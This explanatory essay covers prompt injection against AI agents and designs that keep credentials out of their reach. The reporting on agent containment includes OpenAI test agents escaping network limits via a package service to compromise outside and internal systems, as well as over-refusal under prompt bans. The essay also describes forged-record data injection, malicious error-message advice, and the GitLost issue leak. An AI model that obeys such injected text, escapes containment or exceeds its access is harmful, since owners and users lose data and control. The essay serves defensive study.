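Current models receive instructions and data in one channel, but that alone doesn't make injection unavoidable. A website that builds a database query by joining pieces of text also uses one channel. It can still be safe if it escapes the visitor's text (marks special characters as plain text), because the database parses the query by an exact grammar. A harness can similarly strip special role tokens from untrusted text, so that the remaining role tokens show where each part came from, but nothing guarantees that the model will use them to decide which instructions to follow.

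*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models often accept an approximation of the character that separates fields, whereas an attack on a database works only if the attacker supplies the exact character the parser recognises. When a tool had escaped the attacker's quotation marks, which would have made them harmless to a parser, models still read them as the end of one field and the start of another.

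Whether a model has to act on what it reads depends on its job. An agent that sorts issues must understand a stranger's issue, but it never needs to follow instructions in it. A coding agent, however, is supposed to add a missing header when a server replies that its request lacks one. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CARI*, point out that an agent can't discard error messages and test failures without losing its ability to develop software. Liu and colleagues tested a harder case by planting attacks in coding rule files, which exist to give the assistant instructions. Ignoring every instruction in such a file would protect the assistant from this attack but make the file useless. In their tests on 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, between 41% and 84% of attacks succeeded.

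Vendors have a rule that the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything that arrives through a tool. This settles simple conflicts, but it's less helpful when a user tells the agent to follow the setup guide in an unfamiliar project, because the user has then given some authority to whoever wrote the guide. Training also gives a model only a strong tendency to follow the rule, and nobody can list the exceptions in advance.

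The argument therefore gives good reason to think that training alone can't guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions. It doesn't establish how often attacks would succeed, and is consistent with a rate of one in ten or one in ten million.

### SQL injection and phishing

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a website looks up customers by name, placing whatever a visitor types between two quotation marks in a query. If a visitor types a quotation mark and then a command, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the query's structure before inserting the name as a value, so nothing in the name can change that structure.

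SQL injection is nearly thirty years old. David C says it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases but few were protected against the attack. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. He fears that as developers add language models to most applications, there will be a similar wave of breaches without a similar cure.

Parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection, are hard to adapt to agents because the data an agent reads often has to affect what it does. A database loses nothing by preventing a customer's name from changing the structure of a query, but a coding agent needs to change its next step in response to an error message. An agent that can only pick a label from a fixed list comes much closer to a parameterised query, but that restriction is a defence outside the model.

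OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In the company's demonstration, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent came across a planted email that led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive.

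Guan also compared prompt injection to phishing, which is probably a better guide to its future than SQL injection. But unlike employees, all copies of a model are the same, so a message that fools one copy will often fool others in a similar setting, and an attacker can rehearse in private. Vendors can also retrain every copy at once, which no company can do with its employees. After its own testing uncovered a new class of attack, OpenAI sent a newly trained model to all Atlas users. The phishing comparison suggests that the success rate will stay above zero, but not how high it will be.

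### What the impossibility results assume

Apart from random sampling, a model's output depends only on the token sequence it receives. If an attacker can produce the same sequence as a genuine instruction, no training can make the model treat the two differently. Reserved role tokens largely prevent attackers from imitating developer or user messages this way, but not from imitating genuine instructions that arrive through a tool. For example, an email sent from a manager's stolen account can contain exactly the same tokens as one the manager wrote.

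Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) proved a more general result in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. If training makes the bad component rare but doesn't remove it, some prompt can still bring it out, and longer prompts do so more reliably.

In a simplified version, the bad component starts with a share *α* of the mixture, and each sentence of the attacker's prompt fits it better than the rest of the mixture by a factor of e^*β*. After *n* sentences, the odds of bad behaviour are *α*/(1 − *α*) × e^(*βn*). Bad behaviour becomes more likely than not once *n* exceeds ln((1 − *α*)/*α*)/*β*. If *α* is one in a million and *β* is 1, that takes 14 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only about seven more.

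Real agents only partly meet these assumptions. Nobody has shown that a commercial model divides into two such components. An attacker who writes a GitHub issue controls only part of a long context, while the developer and the harness control the rest. And although the theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists, it doesn't give an attacker a practical way to find it.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no efficient filter can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones before the model reads them. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the model having more computing power than the filter. The second condition is realistic, since a filter that used as much computing power as the model would be expensive to run. An agent that can run code could also decode a message that the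 filter had no time to decode. But the attack would succeed only if the agent decoded the message and then followed it, and training can make both less likely.

These theorems are about what a model might output or what a filter might miss. They don't show whether a useful agent must have access to a credential.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Vendors call the order of authority an instruction hierarchy. They teach it by giving a model many examples in which sources conflict, such as a web page that contradicts the user, and rewarding the model for following the source with more authority. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini this way, using a program that kept generating new attacks during training. The model's average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its other abilities barely declined.

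OpenAI built a language model to attack the browser agent in Atlas. The attacking model sends an injection to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would respond. It then revises the injection based on the agent's simulated reasoning and actions, repeating this several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI trains the agent on the attacks that succeed. OpenAI hides the agent's reasoning from outsiders, so access to it should help the attacking model find weaknesses before they do. The model's attacks have led the agent through harmful tasks tens or even hundreds of steps long, using some strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found.

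A later attacker, GPT-Red, learned by playing against other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, 3.77% of attempts succeeded. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct attacks and 97.13% robust against indirect ones, which means failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%.

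The gap between direct and indirect attacks is consistent with the shared-channel argument. In a direct attack, a user tries to override the developer, and the instruction hierarchy clearly ranks the developer higher. In an indirect attack, the model has to use the hostile material for its task without following the instructions in it. Indirect injection is also the kind that matters most for credential theft.

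### Success rates for current models

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Many come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The benchmark grew out of a public competition in which participants wrote injections against leading models. Gray Swan kept the injections that worked on several models and now replays them against new models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the competition in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

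The table gives results from the system cards, or safety reports, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 in September. A scenario is one simulated task with an attack goal.

| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan's stored attacks, September | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | Same test | 1 / 10 / 15 | 0.4% / 3.6% / 4.8% |
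| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Same test | 15 | 9.2% |
| Fable 5.1 | Trained attacker, coding tasks, September | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1 with injection detectors | Same test | 200 per scenario | 2.05% of attempts; 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5 | Browser tasks, July | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Opus 5 with "auto mode" safeguards | Same test | 10 per scenario | 0% of attempts; 0 of 129 scenarios |

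Newer models are already in use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

Models have become better at resisting injected instructions. In the July browser test, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the previous model, Opus 4.8, and 3.70% against Opus 5. Both models faced the same attacks, so an easier test can't explain the drop. Anthropic reports that when the attacker had 15 attempts, most models from other companies failed between 24% and 53% of the time on the stored attacks, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

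The comparison between companies needs some care because nobody wrote these attacks for Fable 5.1. Attacks tailored to one model tend to work best on that model, so Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous requests also sent about half of the coding runs to an older model, Opus 4.8. This seems to have made little difference, because the attack success rate was 0.06% for the older model's runs and 0.07% for the rest.

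How OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rank on robustness depends on which attacks are used. In OpenAI's indirect injection tests, Luna was the most robust of the three models, at 2.94%, and Sol the least. The order was reversed on Gray Swan's stored attacks. Anthropic's July card reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time against Luna and 20.0% against Sol.

The zero failure rate on browser tasks received the most attention, including a headline from The Decoder that *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Opus 5 achieved that result with auto mode, which adds a detector for injected text and a separate check on risky actions. Without these safeguards, it failed in 11 scenarios. Auto mode also cut Claude Mythos 5's failure rate from 29.7% to zero, so most of the protection in that case came from outside the model.

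A measured attack success rate of zero also has a margin of error. When no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. Ten attempts on each of 129 scenarios make 1,290 trials, for an upper limit of about 0.2%. But attempts on the same scenario are closely related, and if each scenario counts as one trial, the limit is about 2.3%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Anthropic developed those attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and an attacker who studied auto mode might do better.

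### One per cent, a hundred times

A low success rate per injection attempt can still mean a high risk over many attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. One success may be enough for an attacker to steal a bearer credential and use it.

Measured results are usually lower than this calculation predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for a model from late 2025, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, without safeguards. The last row uses Fable 5.1's average rate across all coding attempts.

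| Model | Rate per attempt | Attempts | If independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 77.5% of scenarios |

The main reason is that scenarios differ. Suppose a model resists every attack in half of them and fails 2% of the time in the other half. Its average failure rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios, because the attacks never work in half of them. Against Fable 5.1, all 200 attempts failed in nine of the 40 coding scenarios. An owner is much safer than the average suggests if their setup resembles those nine, and less safe if it resembles the others, but they have no easy way to know which it resembles.

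Other factors raise or lower the number. An attacker who learns from each failure will have better odds on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. But a defender may notice the failures. David C recommends recording failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. If a person still reads the issues on a public GitHub project, they would almost certainly notice 200 odd ones from the same stranger.

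The outcomes of attacks on different victims are also correlated. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a 1% success rate, the email would succeed against ten agents on average, but if the agents all use the same model in similar ways, it might succeed against none of them or several hundred. An attacker can test messages in private until one works, then send only that one.

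### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence only against known attacks can overstate how well it resists new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tuned attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods including reinforcement learning, random search and human effort. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

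Those were 2025 defences, and Anthropic now cites the paper as a reason to use attackers that adapt. Its coding test uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines search and reinforcement learning with human insight. Shade trains on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then attacks the new model in the same scenarios without further training. Training on the exact setup gives Shade an advantage that a real thief usually lacks, but the lack of training against the new model makes the test easier for that model.

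Fable 5.1 has the best record on stored attacks and one of the worst on this test. Claude Sonnet 5 did far better against Shade, with an attack success rate of 0.3% and seven scenarios broken. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.56% in the July card to 2.68% in September. Anthropic corrected an error in its earlier tests, but the error affected runs labelled as having no extended reasoning, and both Opus 5 figures come from runs with extended reasoning. A change in the attacker could raise the rate without any change in the model. Whatever the cause, an owner who read the July figure would have thought the model about five times as robust as it appeared two months later.

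PromptArmor, which sells AI security products, similarly describes its own *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, every earlier perfect score reflected the limits of the attacks.

### False facts in place of false orders

Instruction hierarchy training teaches a model to refuse instructions found in data, but the agent data injection method used by Choi and colleagues doesn't rely on instructions. It disguises an attacker's text as trustworthy information about the task, so the agent does what the user asked using forged information.

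Suppose an agent reads email through a tool that returns each message as a record with a sender and a body. The email service fills in the sender, so the agent has good reason to trust it. An attacker writes a body containing characters that resemble the end of one record and the start of another, with a colleague's address as the second record's sender. A parser would treat this as one email from the attacker, but the model often treats it as two, the second from the colleague.

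Choi and colleagues used this against commercial agents. A comment on a GitHub issue imitated one from a maintainer and got Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run malicious commands. In another attack, a pull request contained a fake tool result, and the agent merged the change without reviewing the real code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

Across six models, between 31.3% and 43.3% of the forgeries worked in JSON, a common format for such records. Against the best available defences for agents, ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while forged data succeeded 50.0% of the time in the worst case. The attacker has to know the format the agent uses, but anyone can study a published harness.

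Vendors could train models on forged records, which would probably lower the attack's success rate, as similar training did for injected orders. But the attack exposes a gap in the hierarchy, which ranks instructions above data but treats all data alike. The harness already has a record of who wrote each comment, so it could check the author before allowing a command. The model's reading of the punctuation would then matter much less.

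### Error messages as a way in

Fu and colleagues studied attacks through error messages, the material a coding agent can least ignore. In their scenario, several people build parts of one application, and the attacker controls one part, such as the server that the others' agents call. When an agent calls it, the server returns an error with malicious advice on how to fix the problem. The attacker is entitled to report that the server is failing, but not to change files or read credentials on a colleague's machine.

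The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%, across five models. They worked less often on commercial agents, succeeding 61.3% of the time on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Both products resisted many messages that named a suspicious command or path, but several of those attacks worked again once the researchers described the same action as routine maintenance. Some of the ten attacks wasted computing time or altered the project rather than targeting secrets, so the 94.8% figure is not a rate of credential theft. The attacker also needs control of a working component, which is much harder to get than permission to open an issue.

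One experiment kept the malicious text identical and changed only where the agent met it:

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A debugging file in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log from the running program | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| An error returned by the agent's own action | 93.3% | 97.8% |

Both models are weaker than the current leaders, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a single success rate can be misleading. Sonnet 4.5 would look almost immune in a benchmark that planted attacks only in files, and almost defenceless in one that planted them in error messages.

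The researchers also tried adding warnings to the prompt. General security advice had little effect. Explicit bans on certain operations stopped many attacks but also led the agents to refuse a good deal of legitimate work. However much training a model has had, it can't reliably tell from the text of an error message alone whether a request is legitimate, because that depends on what the sender has authority over. The same advice to change a file's permissions may be sound from one colleague and hostile from another.

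## Can an agent do its work without holding the keys?

If a model can't reliably tell a legitimate request from a hostile one, developers can assume it will sometimes obey a hostile one and design the rest of the system so that doing so causes little harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues for this approach in detail. The researchers want developers to treat the model the way an operating system treats an untrusted program. The program may request anything, but separate software decides what it gets.

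That software, called a reference monitor, checks each action against a written policy before the action happens. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads later can widen it. If a hijacked model tries to send a key to a stranger and the monitor blocks the attempt, the researchers don't count that as a security failure. The protection works only if every action must pass through the monitor.

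The paper reviews eleven published attacks on agents, including the one in which Claude Code sent secrets out through network lookups. In all eleven, information went somewhere it should not have, and in at least six the agent also had more permission than its task required. The researchers chose the attacks and judged them afterwards, so the review can't be used to predict how many future attacks such controls would stop, but it does suggest that the controls were missing where they were needed.

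A serious objection is that a capable agent will find a flaw in whatever contains it. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards off, escaped their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. They compromised systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker. The researchers blame OpenAI's containment design, because the package service could make requests that the agents themselves could not. That explanation is reasonable, but it means a general-purpose service had become part of the security boundary. Software that guards credentials is also part of that boundary, so it has to withstand attack by the agent it serves.

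### Three abilities that are dangerous together

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. For example, attackers can't instruct an agent that never reads untrusted content, and an agent that can't communicate externally has no way to send them the data it finds.

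Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a similar list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. A person or another reliable check has to approve its actions.

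In Meta's example, a spam message could make an email assistant forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or give it a test mailbox with nothing private in it. The developer could also let it send email only to trusted recipients or after the user has checked the draft. Each option blocks the theft but makes the assistant less useful.

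Willison's list covers data theft, while Meta's also covers damage. For example, an agent that reads public issues and can delete a production database, but cannot send data out, lacks one part of the trifecta yet breaks the Rule of Two. Meta's rule therefore covers credential misuse as well as exposure. Under the rule, hiding a key is not enough, because an agent that can reach a sensitive service without seeing the key still has property B.

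The rule is easy to misapply. Cline's sorting agent couldn't publish, so its owner might have concluded that it lacked property B, but a shared cache connected it to a workflow that could. Meta also lets an agent acquire the missing property by starting a new session with a fresh context. In Meged's attack on Codex, a file carried the hostile instructions from one run to the next, so a fresh context would not have helped. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to older principles such as giving each program only the privileges it needs.

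### How a credential proxy works

For an agent that needs to call GitHub, a credential proxy works in five steps:

1. The owner gives the token to the proxy and specifies which service may receive it.
2. The agent writes a request without a token and sends it to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks the destination and, in stricter designs, the requested action.
4. If the request passes, the proxy adds the token and forwards it to GitHub.
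5. The proxy passes GitHub's reply back to the agent.

No injection can make the agent disclose the token, because the token is not in the agent's context, its environment or any file it can open. The proxy therefore does not have to detect disguised keys in outgoing data, as a secret scanner does.

*AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the company Tuskira that keeps credentials out of agents' configuration files and checks every MCP tool call against a profile. GitHub's Agentic Workflows keep the model's key in one isolated container and the keys to MCP servers in another.

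The reply in the last step can undo this protection. If a token lets its holder create more tokens, a hijacked agent could request a new one and read it in the reply. A service that repeats the request's headers in its reply would return the original token. The owner therefore has to choose the token's permissions carefully, and the proxy may have to filter the replies.

Some developers expose keys to parts of an agent that don't need them. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve popular open-source agents that test the security of other systems. Each agent has a worker, which runs commands and contacts the outside world, and an orchestrator, which runs the model's loop and coordinates the work. In 11 of the 12, an attacker who could run code in the worker could also reach secrets that the worker did not need for its job, such as API keys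 and records of earlier tests.

In many of these agents, the worker and orchestrator shared a container. RedAmon put them in separate containers but gave both the same internal key, which unlocked the stored conversations of every user on the platform. Pasquini and colleagues recommend treating everything in the worker as public and sending any request that needs a key through the orchestrator. Security-testing agents have unusually broad powers, so the figure of 11 in 12 may not apply to coding assistants. But it is good evidence that these exposures came from how developers arranged the parts, because the worker could have done its job without the secrets.

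### A test of vault-held credentials

Kenney and colleagues tested their company's own product, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. The vault stores each credential in a connector, a record that ties the credential to one service. The researchers decided beforehand what would count as a secure result, then ran code in the sandbox that agents use and made 16 checks. They did two experiments, one with a connector for GitHub and one with a connector for FRED, a service that provides economic data.

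All 16 checks gave the secure result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code supplied no credential, so the vault must have added one. The code then looked for credentials in 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations and found none. It could open the file that lists its own process's environment, the kind of file that had revealed Anthropic's key to Microsoft, but this one contained no recognisable secret.

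The researchers also tested whether the vault would send a credential to the wrong place. Three services that repeat whatever they receive returned no token. OpenAI's API rejected a request as unauthenticated, even with the GitHub connector attached. Two cloud addresses that can issue temporary credentials did not respond within six seconds.

The FRED connector failed because the vault was set up to send the key in a request header, but FRED expects it in the web address and rejected the call. Kenney and colleagues report that the connector did not work but the outcome was secure. The failure also weakens that experiment as a security test, because no successful call showed that the vault was supplying FRED's key.

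The evaluation also did not cover redirects, browser tools or an attacker who controls an approved service, and a search for known key formats can miss an unfamiliar one. The researchers tested whether code could find the key but did not inject instructions into an agent, so their results give little evidence of what a hijacked agent could do with the access the vault gives it.

The vendor's employees rated the likelihood and impact of each threat from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. With the vault in place, the score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for indirect prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connector with too many permissions from 20 to 15. These scores are judgments, but the pattern makes sense because moving a key into a vault doesn't change what the key permits.

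### Shorter and narrower credentials

Giving a credential fewer permissions limits the harm from both theft and misuse. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, advises against giving agents long-lived or shared keys. In the process it describes, a user's request creates a task token tied to that user and to the environment running the agent. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works on one service for a particular action. The service then checks separately whether to allow the action.

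Short-lived tokens help mainly against theft. In the hackerbot-claw campaign, the attacker was using Trivy's stolen token 19 minutes after the workflow ran. A token that expired after ten minutes would have been useless by then, although an automated attack could use one within seconds. Expiry doesn't stop a hijacked agent from misusing a token during its run.

The service determines how narrow a credential can be. GitHub's *Security Architecture* shows that GitHub uses the same permission for adding a label, posting a comment and opening an issue, so a token that lets an agent add labels also lets it comment. To prevent that, the owner needs a proxy or a separate program that allows only adding labels.

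Even a precise permission may not match what the owner wants. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to sign a new contract. No attacker is involved in this example, but an injected instruction could exploit the same gap.

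### Keys that stay in hardware

Anyone who breaks into a proxy can still copy the bearer credential it hides. *Agent Authenticator*, a design published in November 2026, replaces the credential with a key that cannot leave a secure chip. The design adapts passkeys, which let people log in without a password. A passkey is a pair of keys for one website. The private key stays on the user's device, and the browser prevents other sites from using it.

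For an agent, the process works as follows:

1. A secure chip creates a separate pair of keys for each service, which receives only the public key.
2. The owner signs a mandate that lists the permitted services and actions and sets an expiry date.
3. When the agent wants to act, the service sends a new random challenge.
4. The harness supplies the service's address, taken from the live connection and not from the model.
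5. A program outside the agent checks the mandate, and the chip signs the challenge together with the address and the action.
6. The service verifies the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

A stolen token is useless on another machine because the thief doesn't have the key. An agent lured to a fake site can't log in there because it has no key for that address. The owner also has to approve each risky action, such as publishing a package, on a phone or another device, and the approval covers only that action.

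The paper predicts that the design would have blocked Comment and Control, because the agents' environments would have contained no secrets. The paper rates the 2025 attack that copied private repositories into a public pull request as only "contained". The mandate could have limited the agent to certain repositories, but hostile text could still have led it to misuse its access to those.

These predictions are untested, because nobody has built a full version of the design. Malicious code on the same computer couldn't copy a key, but it might get the authenticator to sign a request. To prevent this, the authenticator would check which program is calling it, but an attacker with administrator rights could defeat that check. Many services would also have to change before they could accept such keys. For services that don't change, the authenticator would obtain an ordinary token and keep it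 from the model, much as a proxy does.

### Separating reading from acting

Another approach is to give the model no authority to change anything. GitHub's Agentic Workflows do this by dividing each run into stages. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read, write and communicate in ways it should not.

The agent can only read and propose changes, and no proposed change is made until the agent has stopped running. Fixed checks then discard any action of a type the owner has not permitted, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets and unwanted links. A second AI model looks for leaks and malicious changes. An attacker might fool that model too, but it can only accept or reject the output and has no permission to write. Separate jobs, each with only the permissions it needs, carry out the approved actions.

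CaMeL, a research design, makes a similar separation within a single task. It derives the steps from the user's trusted request and checks each tool call against rules, so a web page can supply a value, such as an address or a price, but cannot add a step. Because the value may still be false, the forged records that Choi and colleagues used would remain a problem wherever a permitted step relies on one.

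In July 2026 the security company Noma showed that an attacker could misuse GitHub's design without stealing a key. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the attacker only had to post a carefully written issue in a public repository. The agent then read a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment, which it could do because it had permission both to read the private code and to propose comments.

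According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the researchers said that no change to the code could fix the flaw, but Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes the workflow as misconfigured. Both can be right, because GitHub may have no patch that stops the model from following instructions in such an issue, while an owner can prevent this leak by not letting an agent that answers the public read private repositories. The agent then can't draw on private code in its answers, so the exposure is a design trade-off.

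GitLost also exposes a gap in GitHub's promise, on the product's website, of an agent with "0 secrets". The promise covers the credentials GitHub gives the agent, not everything the agent can read. An agent with no credentials of its own could still publish a password that a developer has left in a private file. GitHub's checks might catch a token in a standard format, but an ordinary password has no fixed format to look for.

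### Browsers that are already logged in

An agent in a browser usually has the user's authority from the start. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, Trail of Bits examined several agentic browsers and found that they automatically attach the user's cookies to the agent's requests. The browser then works like a credential proxy with almost no policy. In one test, hostile text directed the agent to open a site where the user was logged in, find the user's name and put it in a web address the attacker could observe.

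The simplest fix is to run the agent in a separate browser with no cookies. The agent then has no access to the user's accounts, but it also loses much of its usefulness. The user could log in there when a task requires it, which would restore some of that usefulness but also bring back some of the risk. Developers could also build a separate tool for each service, such as one that works only with Gmail, though they might need dozens.

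Trail of Bits would prefer to extend the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. The browser would keep a list of every site whose content entered the conversation. If the list were empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. If it held one site, the agent could contact only that site. If it held two or more, the agent could send no requests, because nobody could tell which site had influenced the model.

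This would block the theft of the user's name, which involved more than one site, but not an attack that stays on one site. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram message that led an agent to collect the names of the user's contacts, and notes that the agent could send such data back through Instagram's own chat. GitHub has the same problem because a stranger's issue and a private repository are on the same site.

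The rule would also prevent some ordinary tasks. An agent comparing prices could not open a second shop's site after reading a page from the first. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the general problem "label explosion". A model mixes everything it reads, so software that labels data by source has to assume that each output depends on everything the model has read. After a few steps the labels no longer distinguish anything, and strict rules block nearly every action.

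### One sorting agent, three designs

Suppose a public project uses an agent to label new issues and reply to their authors. The agent needs a key for the model and a GitHub token that can write to issues. A stranger opens an issue containing instructions, and the model follows them.

**Key in the environment.** The harness stores both credentials as environment variables, which the agent can read. Microsoft obtained an Anthropic key from its test workflow this way. The attacker has the agent post the key in a comment, slightly altered to get past the secret scanner, and then uses it elsewhere until the owner cancels it. The attacker can use a stolen GitHub token the same way until it expires. Even if the owner stops the agent within a minute, the attacker can keep using the credentials.

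When a proxy holds the keys, the agent's environment contains neither credential, so the instruction to post them fails. But the proxy adds the token to any request its rules allow. If the rules check only the destination, the agent can relabel or close every issue, or reply to users with a link to malware. Those replies come from the project's account, so users may trust them. The attacker can also spend the owner's money on the model while the agent is running. GitHub warns that its model proxy does not check which program inside the agent's container is calling it.

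The proxy prevents exposure of the two credentials but not their misuse. It limits misuse to what the agent can do through the proxy, and the misuse ends when the owner stops the agent.

**Proxy plus approval.** A maintainer now has to approve each label and comment, and the proxy forwards only the exact action the maintainer saw. An instruction to close every issue produces a long list of strange requests, which the maintainer can refuse. The attacker's best option is a proposal that looks normal, such as a helpful reply recommending a package the attacker controls, and the attack succeeds if the maintainer approves it.

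Approval also comes too late for anything the agent has already read. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases, where approving the outgoing message "does not undo the sensitive read". If the sorting agent can open private files and its run log is public, their contents may appear in the log even if nobody approves a comment.

| Attacker's aim | Key in the environment | Key behind a proxy | Proxy plus approval |
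| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy a credential | Yes | No, unless a reply contains one | No, unless a reply contains one |
| Use it after the agent stops | Yes, until it expires or the owner cancels it | No | No |
| Spend the owner's model budget | Yes, from any machine | Only while the agent runs | Only while the agent runs |
| Post a malicious comment | Yes | Yes, if the proxy allows comments | Only if the maintainer approves it |
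| Publish private files the agent can read | Yes | Yes | If the maintainer approves, or through an output that needs no approval |

GitHub's Agentic Workflows fall between the last two designs because they replace most human approval with fixed checks. The checks can limit the agent to one comment on the issue that triggered it, but they cannot detect whether the advice in that comment is honest.

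### What these designs cost

Isolation can stop an agent from working. GitHub found that many coding agents expect full access to the machine and "break if containerized naively", because they need compilers, scripts and other programs that the owner has already installed. GitHub therefore lets the agent see the machine's files but covers selected locations with empty folders. The agent can do more this way than in an empty container but, as with any list of forbidden locations, a secret stored somewhere GitHub did not cover would remain readable.

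Setting up a proxy also takes work for each service. The FRED failure came from one wrong assumption about where to put a key, and an owner with thirty services has to get that detail right for each of them. Writing the rules is harder. An owner can easily state that an agent may contact only GitHub, but "do not share sensitive data" requires someone to define what is sensitive in each case. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such instructions into enforceable rules as an unsolved research problem. Letting another language model make the decisions would save effort, but an attacker could try to fool that model too.

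Some services accept only static keys. A proxy can hold such a key, but it can't make the key expire sooner or permit less. The proxy can refuse requests that the key would allow, but anyone who copies the key from the proxy can bypass those refusals. Storing many keys in one place also creates a more valuable target. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face's disclosure in June 2024 that someone had gained unauthorised access to secrets stored for its hosted applications.

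The agent also becomes slower. In GitHub's design, the agent finishes, a second model reviews its output, and only then does another job apply the label. A few minutes' delay hardly matters for sorting issues. The same process could make a product unusable if a programmer is waiting on each command or a browser agent has to click through a dozen pages.

Human approval is the most time-consuming control. If a project receives 40 issues a day and a maintainer spends 30 seconds checking the proposed label and reply for each one, approval takes 20 minutes a day. To check a label properly, the maintainer has to read the issue, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save. Approval is more worthwhile for rare and serious actions, such as publishing a release.

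### What no arrangement removes

Whether the sorting agent's own credentials are exposed depends on how the system is designed. The model can read an issue and propose a label without access to either credential, and GitHub's design already works this way. Design also determines the exposure of the secrets that Pasquini and colleagues found in workers that didn't need them. Cookies in a browser agent are a less clear case. A separate browser removes them, but a user who wants the agent to manage a bank account has to give it access to that account somehow.

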